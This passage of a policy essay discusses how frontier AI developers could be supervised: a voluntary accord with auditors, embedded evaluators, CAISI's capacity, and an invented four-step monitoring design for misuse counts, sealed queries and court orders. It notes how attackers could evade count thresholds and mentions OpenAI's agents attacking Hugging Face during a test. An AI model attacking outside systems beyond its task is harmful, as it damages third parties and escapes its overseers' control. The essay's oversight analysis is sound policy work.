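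| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the company's teams and the auditor, and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord covers monitoring during deployment as well as testing, so an auditor could examine how well a company detects misuse by customers. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to a government office. The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord leaves out two of the main holders of usage records, Amazon and Microsoft, which run other developers' models for their cloud customers.

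The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The deadlines are also loosely worded in places. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

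The administration may do more. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the accord allows for later laws or regulations, and that the government's AI task force has 120 days to consider how to handle the technology. That period started in mid-October and should end around February 12. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them. If the auditors have found anything by then and the companies share the results, those results would be good evidence on whether voluntary checks are enough.

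### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company admit a permanent team from an outside organisation such as METR. These embedded evaluators would have the same access as an employee, which is much deeper than an annual audit gives. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

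In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law and reported that Anthropic had started working with them. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the rest of the plan. Companies would assess a model's risks from the start of its training or internal use. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for such decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily.

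The supervisor Wills has in mind is a public official who can impose penalties, whereas an embedded evaluator from a private organisation can only report what it finds unless a law gives its findings some effect. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, shows one way to do that. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to notify it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

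The draft would let developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an evaluator may still want to please it to get a new contract next year. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign the evaluators. The draft would also let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. If an evaluator found that a company's misuse filters had been off for months, the 72-hour rule might not require a report.

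Critics question whether the head of a leading AI company should design its supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. A leading company could benefit from rules that slow its rivals. This is a reason for Congress to write the rules itself and consult widely, but it doesn't make embedded evaluators a bad idea, since they would examine Anthropic too.

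In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, but agrees with Amodei that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Liability is a useful addition to supervision because a victim can sue even if a captured supervisor does nothing. OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on AI in an essay published the same day as Amodei's, but according to Parekh, they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits.

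Amodei's September description of the evaluators' job hardly mentions customers. A law could also require evaluators to check how the company detects misuse and whether its published usage figures are accurate. They could do this with the artificial attempts described above and a small sample of alerts from which the company had removed personal details.

### Does any agency have the staff?

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements, is the nearest thing to a federal AI supervisor. The Next Web reported in spring 2026 that CAISI had fewer than 200 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models the public has never seen. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let it test their models too. But CAISI can't issue subpoenas, compel a developer to disclose anything or block a release.

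CAISI's reported budget of $15 million seems too small for even the work it does now. Divided among 200 people, that would be $75,000 each, with nothing left for computing, so the office probably has far fewer than 200 staff, or other parts of the government pay some of its costs. The investigation into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and forty like it would use up the whole budget.

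Permanent teams would need people more than money. If a government assigned 15 to 20 officials to each of the six companies in the White House accord, as the Federal Reserve did for the largest banks, it would need 90 to 120 officials. Assuming each official costs $400,000 a year, including computing and office costs, the teams would cost $36 million to $48 million a year. Developers could cover this through fees, as banks commonly do. The fees would be small compared with the billions of dollars the largest developers spend on AI.

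It is harder to find 100 qualified people who are willing to leave the industry and whom politicians will accept. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run CAISI. According to The Next Web, the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which it was fighting. Other experts may now hesitate to apply. A ban on anyone who has worked for a developer would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models, so it would be better to bar new hires from supervising their former employers for a few years.

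New York's new AI office will be part of the department that already supervises banks and insurers, so it can borrow experienced examiners. But its staff will still have to learn how frontier models work, which bank examiners can't teach them.

### An illustration: four steps from a test to a court order

The following design is an illustration, and its figures are invented. It starts with information about models and lets officials learn about users only when they have a specific reason.

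| Step | What allows it | What the supervisor learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report | Training or release of a frontier model | Test results, with and without safeguards | The law requires it |
| Usage statistics | A model breaks into a well-defended network in tests | Weekly number of accounts that ask for help with a break-in | The law sets the trigger |
| Sealed query | The weekly number rises far above normal | Answers to a few fixed questions, without names or text | An independent privacy official |
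| Individual records | Evidence of a specific crime | Nothing directly; police receive the records of particular accounts | A judge |

Suppose a new model passes the network test, and its developer and the cloud companies that host it start reporting the weekly counts. These have averaged 400 accounts for earlier models, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count normally varies) of 40. The supervisor may ask for a sealed query if the count exceeds 520, which is three standard deviations above the average. In the sixth week after release, the count reaches 560.

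Companies must now preserve the flagged accounts' records on their own servers for 90 days, so that routine deletion doesn't destroy the evidence. The supervisor asks which kinds of organisation the requests concern and how many accounts sent nearly identical instructions. The query runs in a secure environment and returns only totals. The supervisor learns that about 150 accounts sent almost the same instructions, all aimed at one brand of hospital software, and warns the software's maker and the hospitals that day without knowing who the users are.

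The 150 accounts might belong to a criminal group, or to students on a security course doing the same homework on a practice copy of the software. A further query could count how many of the accounts tried to reach a real hospital's network. If many did, police could use that result to ask a judge for those accounts' records. In the United States, it is still unclear whether a warrant can identify people by what they asked a chatbot, so the judge might refuse, but the hospitals would already have been warned.

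The design could fail at each step. If the tests miss the model's ability, nobody would start counting, so a supervisor should also be able to start the counts after a serious incident. The counts would never include open-weight models running on private computers, and they would include customers with zero-retention contracts only if the provider kept a tally of their alerts.

These counts can reveal a wave of attacks but not a small, skilled group. Five extra accounts would raise the weekly number from 400 to 405, which is well within its normal variation. The companies' own investigators would still have to find such a group. Attackers could also avoid detection by increasing their activity slowly, since a steady rise might never cross the threshold if the supervisor recalculated the average every few weeks. The supervisor should therefore also compare each count with those from the same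 month a year earlier.

The number of false alarms depends on how many things the supervisor watches. If it tracks 20 kinds of misuse at six companies every week, it makes 6,240 comparisons a year. With a threshold of three standard deviations and a bell-shaped distribution, chance alone would produce about eight alarms, which a small team could investigate. With a threshold of two, there would be about 140, and officials would probably begin to approve sealed queries without much thought. An update to a company's detection software could also cause a sudden jump, so the company should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks.

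The process may also be too slow. A weekly count can be seven days old before anyone sees it, and a query and a court order could easily take another week. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face within three days of the test starting. Companies must therefore be free to close accounts and warn victims without waiting for the supervisor.

Finally, a government could use the same system to monitor its critics by adding "planning a protest" to the categories it counts. The statute should list the permitted categories, so that officials can't add one without a public vote in the legislature. The privacy official should also publish the number of sealed queries each year, and the wording of each query once the investigation is over. A government with a loyal legislature could still change the list, but it would have to do so openly.
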